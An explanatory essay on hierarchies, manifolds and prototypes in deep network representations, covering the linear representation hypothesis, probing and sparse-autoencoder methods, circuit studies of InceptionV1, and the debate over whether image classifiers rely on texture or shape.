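# Hierarchies, manifolds and prototypes in the representations of deep networks

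## Representations and the three kinds of structure

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the kind of steps, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers in those steps by adjusting them example by example until the outputs improve. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability research tries to work out these mechanisms, often by examining the intermediate values between input and output. Researchers have reported three kinds of structure in these values. In hierarchies, complex features build on simpler ones, or narrow categories sit inside broad ones. Manifolds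 are curves or surfaces along which a quantity such as size or temperature varies. Prototypes are typical points that stand for whole classes.

### Layers, activations and points

The steps are grouped into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (commonly one that sets negative values to zero), and outputs a new list. The numbers in the list are called *activations*, and each position in the list is a neuron. An input's *representation* at a layer is the full set of activations it produces there.

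A layer of 4,096 neurons turns each input into 4,096 numbers, one per neuron. These numbers locate a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. We can't picture that space, but distances, directions and averages work in it as they do on paper.

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. A convolutional network, the older design for images, slides small filters across the picture, so each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so they cover larger regions of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers mix information between patches through attention, which uses the patches' contents to compute how much each patch contributes to every other. Language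 models are mostly transformers too, but they take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually predict the next one. Each token has its own representation at every layer, so researchers have to specify which token and which layer they are studying.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of fur or the past tense. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Early researchers looked for this arrangement but found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions one that responds to both cats and cars.

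Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed recipe of increases and decreases across many neurons at once. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network encodes each concept along one direction and that a representation is a sum of such directions. In the formalisation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a hidden state is simply the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes. With a strength for each concept, it reads

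$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

where $h$ is the representation, $v_i$ the direction of concept $i$ and $a_i$ how strongly the input shows that concept. The number of concepts $n$ can exceed the number of neurons. If only a few concepts occur in any one input, a layer can hold more directions than it has dimensions, at the price of slight overlaps between them; the name for this is superposition.

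The standard illustration comes from word vectors, where adding a male-to-female direction to the point for "king" gives a point near "queen". How often such analogies work depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of them on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis is nonetheless the default picture. The survey counts 612 papers that use it by name as of December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023, and many of those papers assume it to justify a method.

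The claim that networks represent features as directions is also hard to pin down. The strong version, that they represent all their features this way, has counterexamples, such as the loop on which some language models place the days of the week. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that the claim doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

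Each of the three structures departs from the default hypothesis in a different way. A category tree adds relations between directions that a plain sum leaves out. A manifold replaces the straight line with a curve, and a prototype is a location rather than a direction. *Capsule Lens* (2026), which surveys such geometries, describes the whole field as resting on "suggestive yet partial evidence".

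### Nine animals in two dimensions

An invented example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and nine pictures of animals produce these points:

| | Small | Medium | Large | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | (2, 11) | (5, 14) | (8, 11) | (5, 12) |
| Sparrow | (2, 3) | (5, 6) | (8, 3) | (5, 4) |
| Trout | (22, 7) | (25, 10) | (28, 7) | (25, 8) |

The *prototype* of a class is one point that stands for it, usually the mean (or centroid) of its representations. For owls, the mean is (5, 12). All nine animals lie closer to the mean of their own class than to either of the other two, so a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean would sort them without error.

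The *class manifold* is the whole cloud of points that belong to a class. Following Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, one can write each point as the centroid plus a residual, $x = c + \delta x$, and measure the spread by the class radius $R$, the typical length of the residual divided by the length of the centroid:

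$$R^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \|\delta x\|^2}{\|c\|^2}$$

The owls' residuals are (−3, −1), (0, 2) and (3, −1), with squared lengths 10, 4 and 10. Their average is 8, the centroid has length 13, and $R$ comes to about 0.22. Real classes are looser. For DINOv3, a large vision model, Avidan and colleagues found radii between 0.4 and 4.3, and above 1 the typical residual is longer than the centroid itself. (In neural collapse, a late stage of classifier training, the radius shrinks towards zero.)

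Body size gives a *concept manifold*, a curved, low-dimensional set on which the representations of a concept's values lie. As body size increases, the representations of each class follow the same arch. A concept manifold is easily confused with a class manifold, which is any cloud of same-class points, whatever its shape, while a concept manifold is supposed to have a particular shape. Even for concept manifolds, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the term "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real representations meet the mathematical definition.

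A *category tree* appears in the distances between the means. Owl and sparrow lie 8 apart, and each lies more than 20 from trout. Grouping the nearest means first joins owl and sparrow as birds, then birds and trout as animals, which matches zoological classification.

A *part hierarchy* is the building of complex features out of simpler ones. It concerns how one layer's values arise from those of the previous layer, so it does not appear in the table. Räz gives the usual account of an animal classifier, in which the first layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers detect eyes, ears and fur, and the last layers detect whole animals. In the example, the horizontal coordinate might be large when an earlier layer has detected fins and scales, and small when it has detected feathers.

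Now take the large owl at (8, 11) and split it up:

$$(8, 11) = \underbrace{(5, 8)}_{\text{bird}} + \underbrace{(0, 4)}_{\text{owl}} + \underbrace{(3, -1)}_{\text{large}}$$

The first term is the mean of all the birds. The second is the step from that mean to the owls, which is a branch of the tree. Added together, these two terms give the owl prototype. The third term is a position on the size curve. The three descriptions therefore cover different aspects of the same point, so finding one structure in a layer is not evidence against the others. Researchers can still sensibly dispute how much of the variation each structure accounts for and whether the network relies on it.

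The sum also shows where the linear hypothesis fails. The terms in this example do add, but the size term passes through (−3, −1), (0, 2) and (3, −1), which are not all multiples of a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues describe the general case as an additive mixture of manifolds, with the linear hypothesis as the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

### Probes, PCA, sparse autoencoders and interventions

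A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of a frozen network's activations. In the example, a probe for "fish" only has to check whether the horizontal coordinate exceeds 15. A probe's accuracy can depend on which property it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish *my* stones from *yours* reached 99%.

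A successful linear probe also does not show that a concept's values lie along a straight line. Within each animal class, for example, the sizes lie on an arch, yet the horizontal coordinate alone puts them in order. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore separates three claims that are often treated as one: that a flat boundary can divide the values of a concept, that the concept has a consistent direction, and that the vectors of simple concepts add up to those of composite ones. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but it does not guarantee the second.

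*Principal component analysis* (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Most published pictures of representation space plot only the first two or three components, so they don't show any structure in the later ones. For the nine animals, the first component is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 88% of the variance. A plot of that component alone would put the owls exactly on top of the sparrows.

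PCA can never return more directions than the layer has neurons, which is a serious limit if superposition is real. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) gets round it. This is a small two-layer network that researchers train to rewrite each representation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$. An encoder computes a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and the training minimises

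$$\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z)$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. Researchers hope that each dictionary direction will match one feature. SAEs are built on the linear hypothesis, and they lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the reconstructions of a 16-million-direction SAE back into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

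All these methods only observe representations. In an *intervention*, experimenters change a representation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. Adding (0, −8) to the representation of the large owl gives exactly that of the large sparrow, so a network that relies on this geometry should now output "large sparrow". Activation patching replaces values in the representation with values from a run on a different input. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced an intervention that deletes a property from the representation to test whether performance on the main task suffers. Experimenters can also manipulate the input, as with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

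### Three questions to ask of any structure

**Does it exceed what chance would give?** The nine animals would fail this test, because every set of points has a mean, some smooth arch or line passes through any three points, and one pair among three class means must be the closest. If the means were scattered at random, that pair would be owl and sparrow one time in three. The test therefore needs a *null comparison*, which is the same measurement on shuffled, random or untrained material.

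Without a baseline, structure produced by the method can be mistaken for structure in the representations. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a demonstration that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that only change smoothly over time or space. Plotting these components against one another often gives shapes that look meaningful. Untrained networks are another baseline. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes scored 94% on a trained language model and 84% on the same architecture with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs fitted to random networks often earn interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead froze parts of the SAE at random values and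 got interpretable directions nearly as often as with fully trained SAEs.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how InceptionV1, a convolutional network, responds to curves as their orientation turns through 360 degrees. If the responses traced a plain circle in representation space, they would vary only at one wave per turn. The measured loop had 18.3% of its variance at two waves per turn and 12.0% at three, compared with 0.04% at each for a plain circle with matched noise. The extra bends are therefore real features of the response, but this test does not show whether later layers depend on them.

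A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the layers after the nine animals only sort fish from birds. They would need only the horizontal coordinate, but a probe on the vertical one would still separate owls from sparrows perfectly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since the figure dropped to about 60% with randomly initialised ones.

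Only an intervention can settle the matter, but interventions can also mislead. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), patching a single direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, making the direction appear to carry a feature it does not. Others dispute that reading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a more general problem with methods that learn which part of a representation to patch. One learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the entire representation scores 100%. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such parts. A simple safeguard is to report the result of patching the whole representation alongside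 the learned patch.

To test whether a structure recurs in other networks, researchers compare relations between points, such as whether the same pictures are close together in both networks, because networks trained separately have no reason to share coordinates. These similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to shared structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for several popular measures, the score of two unrelated representations grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Depth also raises the score when a study compares every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reports the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for both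 effects by shuffling which inputs are paired across the two networks, repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of best match, and counting only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled result.

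## Building objects from edges, textures and parts

A photograph of a dog enters a network as a grid of colour values, each of which carries little information about dogs. According to the part-hierarchy account, the network recognises the dog by assembling it layer by layer, from edges through textures and parts to the whole animal. This account holds only if the network computes complex features from simpler ones and its decisions depend on those complex features. The presence of complex features in later layers is not enough to establish either condition.

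### Pictures of what each layer responds to

The filters in the first layer of a convolutional network apply directly to pixels, so one can print them as small pictures. Deeper filters apply to the outputs of other filters, so printing them gives nothing recognisable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) addressed this problem by running a network in reverse. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To study one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and passed the result back down to the pixels, approximately undoing each operation. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region and discards its position, so they recorded the positions on the way up and used them on the way down.

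They did this for the nine strongest responses of each filter they examined. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. In layer 4 they found filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and in layer 5 filters for entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varied poses. One layer 5 filter responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

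These pictures should be interpreted with some caution. The recorded positions come from one photograph, so each projection inherits part of its layout. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that the method does not always work well without max-pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of the paper's own network. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) raises the broader objection that the interpretation usually relies on visual inspection by the method's inventors.

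Zeiler and Fergus ran a test for parts that doesn't depend on how people interpret pictures. They used five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. If the network represents left eyes as such, covering the left eye should change the representation in a similar way for every dog. In layer 5 it did, to a degree, with an inconsistency score of 0.067 for right eyes, 0.069 for left eyes and 0.079 for noses, against 0.107 for random regions. By layer 7 the gap had nearly closed (about 0.069 against 0.073), perhaps because the upper layers are separating breeds. Five dogs is a small sample, but the random regions provide a null comparison, which the pictures lack.

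### A car detector in readable weights

An ordered series of pictures doesn't show how one layer's features arise from those of the layer before. To find out, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the weights of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. Once researchers know what the neurons in two neighbouring layers detect, they can try to work out from the weights between them how the later neurons combine the earlier features. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, with one weight for each position at which the earlier neuron can respond.

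Curve detectors are the clearest example. An early layer contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Their inputs include detectors for smaller curves in the previous layer. When a small-curve detector has the same orientation as the later neuron, the positive weights in the grid connecting them form a curve, so the later neuron responds when small curves line up along a larger one. The weights from detectors for small curves of the opposite orientation are negative. *Structuring Sparsity* later measured the loop that the responses of such curve detectors trace.

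The car detector sits in a middle-to-late layer called mixed4c. It uses detectors from earlier layers to respond to windows at the top of its region and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the article, lists the car body as a third component. A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how the grid could let the neuron detect the arrangement of parts as well as their presence. Suppose that a window contributes +1 in the upper half of the region and −1 in the lower half, and that a wheel does the reverse. Windows above wheels then give a sum of 2, while the same parts upside down give −2, which the nonlinear step turns into 0.

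InceptionV1 detects dog heads with a more elaborate circuit. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other and then feed into neurons that respond to both orientations. Olah and colleagues found this surprising, since a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

An interpretation of a network's weights can be plausible but wrong, so interventions are the most important evidence here. Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* report that deleting the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. His team also used a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers by hand, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This would be unlikely if the team had seriously misread the weights.

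The rest of the network is less well understood. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of its 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers, so the largest gaps are in the later layers, where objects are detected. InceptionV1 may also be a favourable case. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used the same network, under its other name GoogLeNet, because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Even in this network, the car circuit is harder to trace one layer later. The car detector's signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of feeding a single new car neuron. This is an instance of superposition, and it means that a dog neuron's weights combine the patterns for dogs and cars.

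### Tracing concepts through a whole network

Kowal and two colleagues avoid the problem of mixed neurons by working with clusters of whole representations. Their method, which Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, presented in 2024, starts with photographs of one class, say tow trucks, and proceeds in three steps:

1. At the last layer under study, the method groups the positions in each photograph by the similarity of their activations, which divides the photograph into regions. It divides each region again using the activations of the layer below, and continues downwards.
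2. It cuts out every region, blanks the rest of the picture, and runs the cut-outs through the network. Then it clusters their activations across all the photographs. The centre of each cluster is a concept, and nobody has to supply a label for it.
3. It measures the links between concepts at different layers.

To weight the link from "wheels" to a later concept, "wheel on the road", Kowal and colleagues first train a linear probe to separate wheel cut-outs from random images, which gives a direction for wheels at the earlier layer. They then calculate, for each cut-out of the later concept, whether a tiny step in the wheel direction would move its later representation closer to the centre of the "wheel on the road" cluster. The link weight is the share of cut-outs for which it would, so if the step helps for 30 of 40 cut-outs, the weight is 0.75. They repeat the calculation with different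 sets of random images and discard links that fail a significance test.

In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the tow-truck graph largely matches the part-hierarchy account. Oriented patterns and a brown colour feed a concept of green and brown stripes in the second layer. Several layers later, wheels and patches of asphalt feed "wheel on the road". The final concepts include tow trucks, but also roads, trees and people. Three quite different networks had the most concepts at 30–40% of their depth, with around 20 when averaged over ten classes. The number fell to about two at the end, usually one for the object and one for the background. The graphs can also help explain errors. When ResNet50 labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, its representations of the wheels and handlebars were close to its tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four layers studied, its representation of the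 folding hood was closer to a rickshaw concept.

Some of this tree's structure comes from the method rather than the network. The first step cuts large regions into smaller ones on the way down, so the early concepts are bound to cover smaller pieces of the picture. The links are better evidence about the network, because nothing in the method forces asphalt to contribute to a wheel on a road. But a link's weight reflects only how often a step helps, not how much. Kowal and colleagues also suppressed concepts in four networks and found that accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This is a fairly weak test, because in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of what the network represents. Subtracting almost any average of real activations should therefore do more damage. Suppressing concepts from unrelated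 classes would be a harder comparison.

A convolutional network's architecture imposes part of the progression from small to large, since an early neuron covers only a small patch of the image. In a vision transformer, attention can mix information from opposite corners of the image in the first layer, so early features need not be local. When Kowal and colleagues studied one such model, ViT-b, they had to use the average distance over which attention operates in place of the size of the patch a neuron covers. They found that transformers also end with about two concepts per class, but the number of links per concept stayed roughly constant until the final layer, while in convolutional networks it declined with depth. Transformers seem to combine concepts too, but the textbook picture of a steadily narrowing pyramid describes convolutional networks better.

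### Why depth should help

There is also a theoretical case for part hierarchies. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) asked how many examples a network needs to learn a hierarchy. They built artificial data in which they knew the right answer, using a random hierarchy model that generates each input by expanding a class label through nested rules.

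A small version has two classes and three levels. A rule replaces the label with one of three possible pairs of high-level symbols. Each symbol in that pair then expands into one of three pairs of lower-level symbols, and each of those expands once more. After three rounds, the label has become a string of eight symbols from an alphabet of three. If the label were "dog", the high-level symbols might be a head and a body, and the final string a set of edges. The three alternatives for a symbol are synonyms, like three ways to draw the same ear. Cagnetta and colleagues choose the rules at random, except that no pair may come from two different symbols, so every string has exactly one correct label.

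Generating a string takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among three alternatives. Each class therefore has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ strings, and the two classes together have 4,374. A network trains on some of these strings and has to classify the others. For deep networks, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples needed is about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of synonyms and $L$ the number of levels. Here that makes $2 \times 3^3 = 54$. The formula is an approximation for large $m$, so 54 is only a rough guide, but the growth is the important part. A fourth level would raise the requirement to 162 examples, while the number of possible strings would jump to almost 29 million.

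The formula comes from a counting argument. Within each class, two synonymous pairs occur equally often because they stand for the same higher-level symbol. Pairs that are not synonyms usually differ in how often they occur in each class, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore find the synonyms by counting, if the sample is large enough for these differences to stand out from the noise.

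In the small version, $m^L = 27$ routes lead from a label to a pair of symbols at a given position. With an alphabet of $v = 3$ symbols there are $mv = 9$ possible pairs, so three routes lead to each pair on average. Random variation around an average of three is about $\sqrt{3}$, or 58% of the average, and this variation is the signal. Now take $P$ training examples. About $P/(n_c m v) = P/18$ of them have a given label and a given pair at that position. With 54 examples this is also three, so the sampling noise is 58% too. In general, the signal equals the noise when

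$$\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2} = \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}$$

and solving for $P$ gives $n_c m^L$. The size of the alphabet cancels out.

A learner that treats synonymous pairs alike can reduce the eight symbols to four, then to two, then to the label. Deep networks appear to do something similar. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the activations changed. With about $P^*$ training examples, swaps at the lowest level stopped affecting the second layer, and removing the effect of swaps at each higher level took one more layer. Networks with a single hidden layer did not learn this solution, and the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the total number of possible strings.

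Depth alone was not enough either. Deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where their features barely change from their random starting values, needed exponentially many examples. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between low-level pairs and labels, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. On this argument, a hierarchy is learnable because its lowest level gives some information about the label.

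The model's fit to photographs is harder to judge. For CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. The formula then gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable instead of measuring them, and the range is wide. More fundamentally, the label in the model depends on every symbol of the input, whereas a patch of fur may be enough to identify a dog in a photograph. A network could then do well without combining parts into a whole animal. The theory explains how a deep network can learn a hierarchy that its task requires, but it doesn't establish how much of a hierarchy ImageNet requires.

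### Which features the classifier relies on

Fel and colleagues addressed that question in 2024 by giving each feature a complexity score. For the study, Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and split the activations of its second-to-last layer into 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons. They then tested how well a linear probe could predict each feature's value from each of the $n$ layers they examined. The complexity of a feature $z$ for an input $x$ is

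$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I(f_\ell(x) \to z)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the representation at layer $\ell$ and $I$ measures how much a linear probe's uncertainty about $z$ falls once it has access to that layer. Suppose that for four layers $I$ is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 for a colour feature. The average is 0.9, so $K$ is 0.1. For a whisker feature with 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, $K$ is 0.7. A simple feature is one that a probe can read early and throughout.

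The simplest features responded to sky and sea colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex included those for ears, whiskers and insect legs. This matches the usual order, but curves also ranked as complex, even though InceptionV1 has curve detectors in an early layer. The two studies used different networks, and a curve feature near the output may involve more than an early curve detector does. The score $K$ is also known to come out too high when an early layer holds a feature in a form that a linear probe can't read.

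ResNet50 is not a simple assembly line, because it has skip connections. Each block adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input:

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell(f_\ell(x))$$

The copy lets a feature pass through many blocks almost unchanged. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. For the simple ones, the copied part already carried nearly all the information after the third block. The complex ones formed gradually, through both the copies and the new computations. A layer near the output therefore contains colour detectors alongside whisker detectors, and a feature's presence there doesn't mean the network used the intervening layers to build it.

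The trained classifier tends to rely most on simple features. The last step from features to class scores is linear, so Fel and colleagues could calculate exactly how much each feature adds to a score. They measured a feature's importance by averaging the size of this contribution over many images. Importance had no clear relation to complexity after the first pass through the training data, but after 90 passes the important features tended to be the simple ones. The most important 1% even became simpler during training, meaning that probes could read them from earlier layers. This reliance on simple features is consistent with the finding that many ImageNet classifiers use texture rather than shape.

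An average over images can understate the importance of rare features, though. A whisker detector that responds to one photograph in a thousand will have a low average even if it determines the network's answer for that photograph. Olah's deletion of the right-facing head detector suggests that some complex features determine the network's answers.

Zeiler and Fergus tested directly which parts of a photograph affected a network's classification by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the class scores at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture remained visible, the top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In the other two examples, the most active feature in layer 5, near the top of the hierarchy, was not the one that mattered most to the classification. In a picture of a car,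 the strongest layer 5 filter responded to lettering, but the score for the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third picture, the strongest filter responded to human faces, while the score depended on a dog.

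## Whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape

If a network recognizes a dog by assembling edges, textures and parts, its label should depend on the dog's shape, but if it uses only the fur, the label should depend on texture. Researchers can't tell which strategy a network uses from ordinary photographs, because an object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same class. They have therefore altered photographs so that the two cues disagree or one is missing. Since 2018 these experiments have led to opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same network.

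### Silhouettes and small patches

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 40 silhouettes of animals and manmade objects, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The network's top label matched the shape for 5 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31.

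A later experiment in the study was more informative because it separated local shape from global shape. When Baker and colleagues kept the small features of an object's contour but disrupted its overall form, human accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the small features instead, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks can use relations between neighbouring edges but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

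In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without using any global shape. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with many of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that even the neurons in its last layer respond to only a small square of the picture. It computes a score for every class from each square, then averages the scores over all the squares. The average doesn't depend on where the squares are, so the network can't use their arrangement, and five wheels scattered over a picture would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

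ImageNet pictures are 224 pixels wide in these experiments. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among BagNet's top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, the same as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in image recognition. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

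BagNets can classify most ImageNet images from local patches alone, but ordinary networks might work differently. To test this, Brendel and Bethge blanked out patches of an image one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of blanking out well-separated patches add up. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed more interaction between patches. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs into textures, which reduced VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling algorithm preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations, and it fails for ResNets, so this result may not carry over to them.

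### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 everyday categories, keeping only pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images by style transfer, which adjusts a picture until a network's responses to it match the content of one source and the texture statistics of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. Human participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons.

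The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Suppose a network sees 100 cue-conflict images and picks the shape's class for 20, the texture's class for 60 and some other class for 20. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. The last 20 answers don't enter the calculation.

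The human participants had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. GoogLeNet, in which Olah and colleagues found the car detector, had 31.2%. A network can therefore contain a circuit that detects windows above wheels and still usually classify by texture when texture and shape conflict.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because of their training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, so the architecture doesn't force a network to rely on texture. BagNets limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-five accuracy of 10.0% on the repainted pictures, compared with 70.0% on the ordinary ones. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs had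 a top-one accuracy of 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

### Removing one cue at a time

Seven years after the cue-conflict images, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to them:

- The textures are impure. They carry colour and pieces of contour as well. Geirhos and colleagues had in fact counted a picture of many bottles as a bottle texture.
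- Style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that pools evidence over all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture.
- The icons that the participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape when they were unsure.

They also argued that a conflict between cues shows which one is more salient, which may not be the one a network needs for ordinary photographs. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape too. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve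 networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that people and a selection of the networks kept.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
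| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT (trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the training pictures in more varied ways, raised the 28% to 62% with the same architecture. This fits an earlier result from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith. According to Burgert and colleagues, that paper traced texture bias mainly to training objectives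 and alterations of the training pictures, and less to architecture. But training doesn't explain everything, since MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet remained below 25%.

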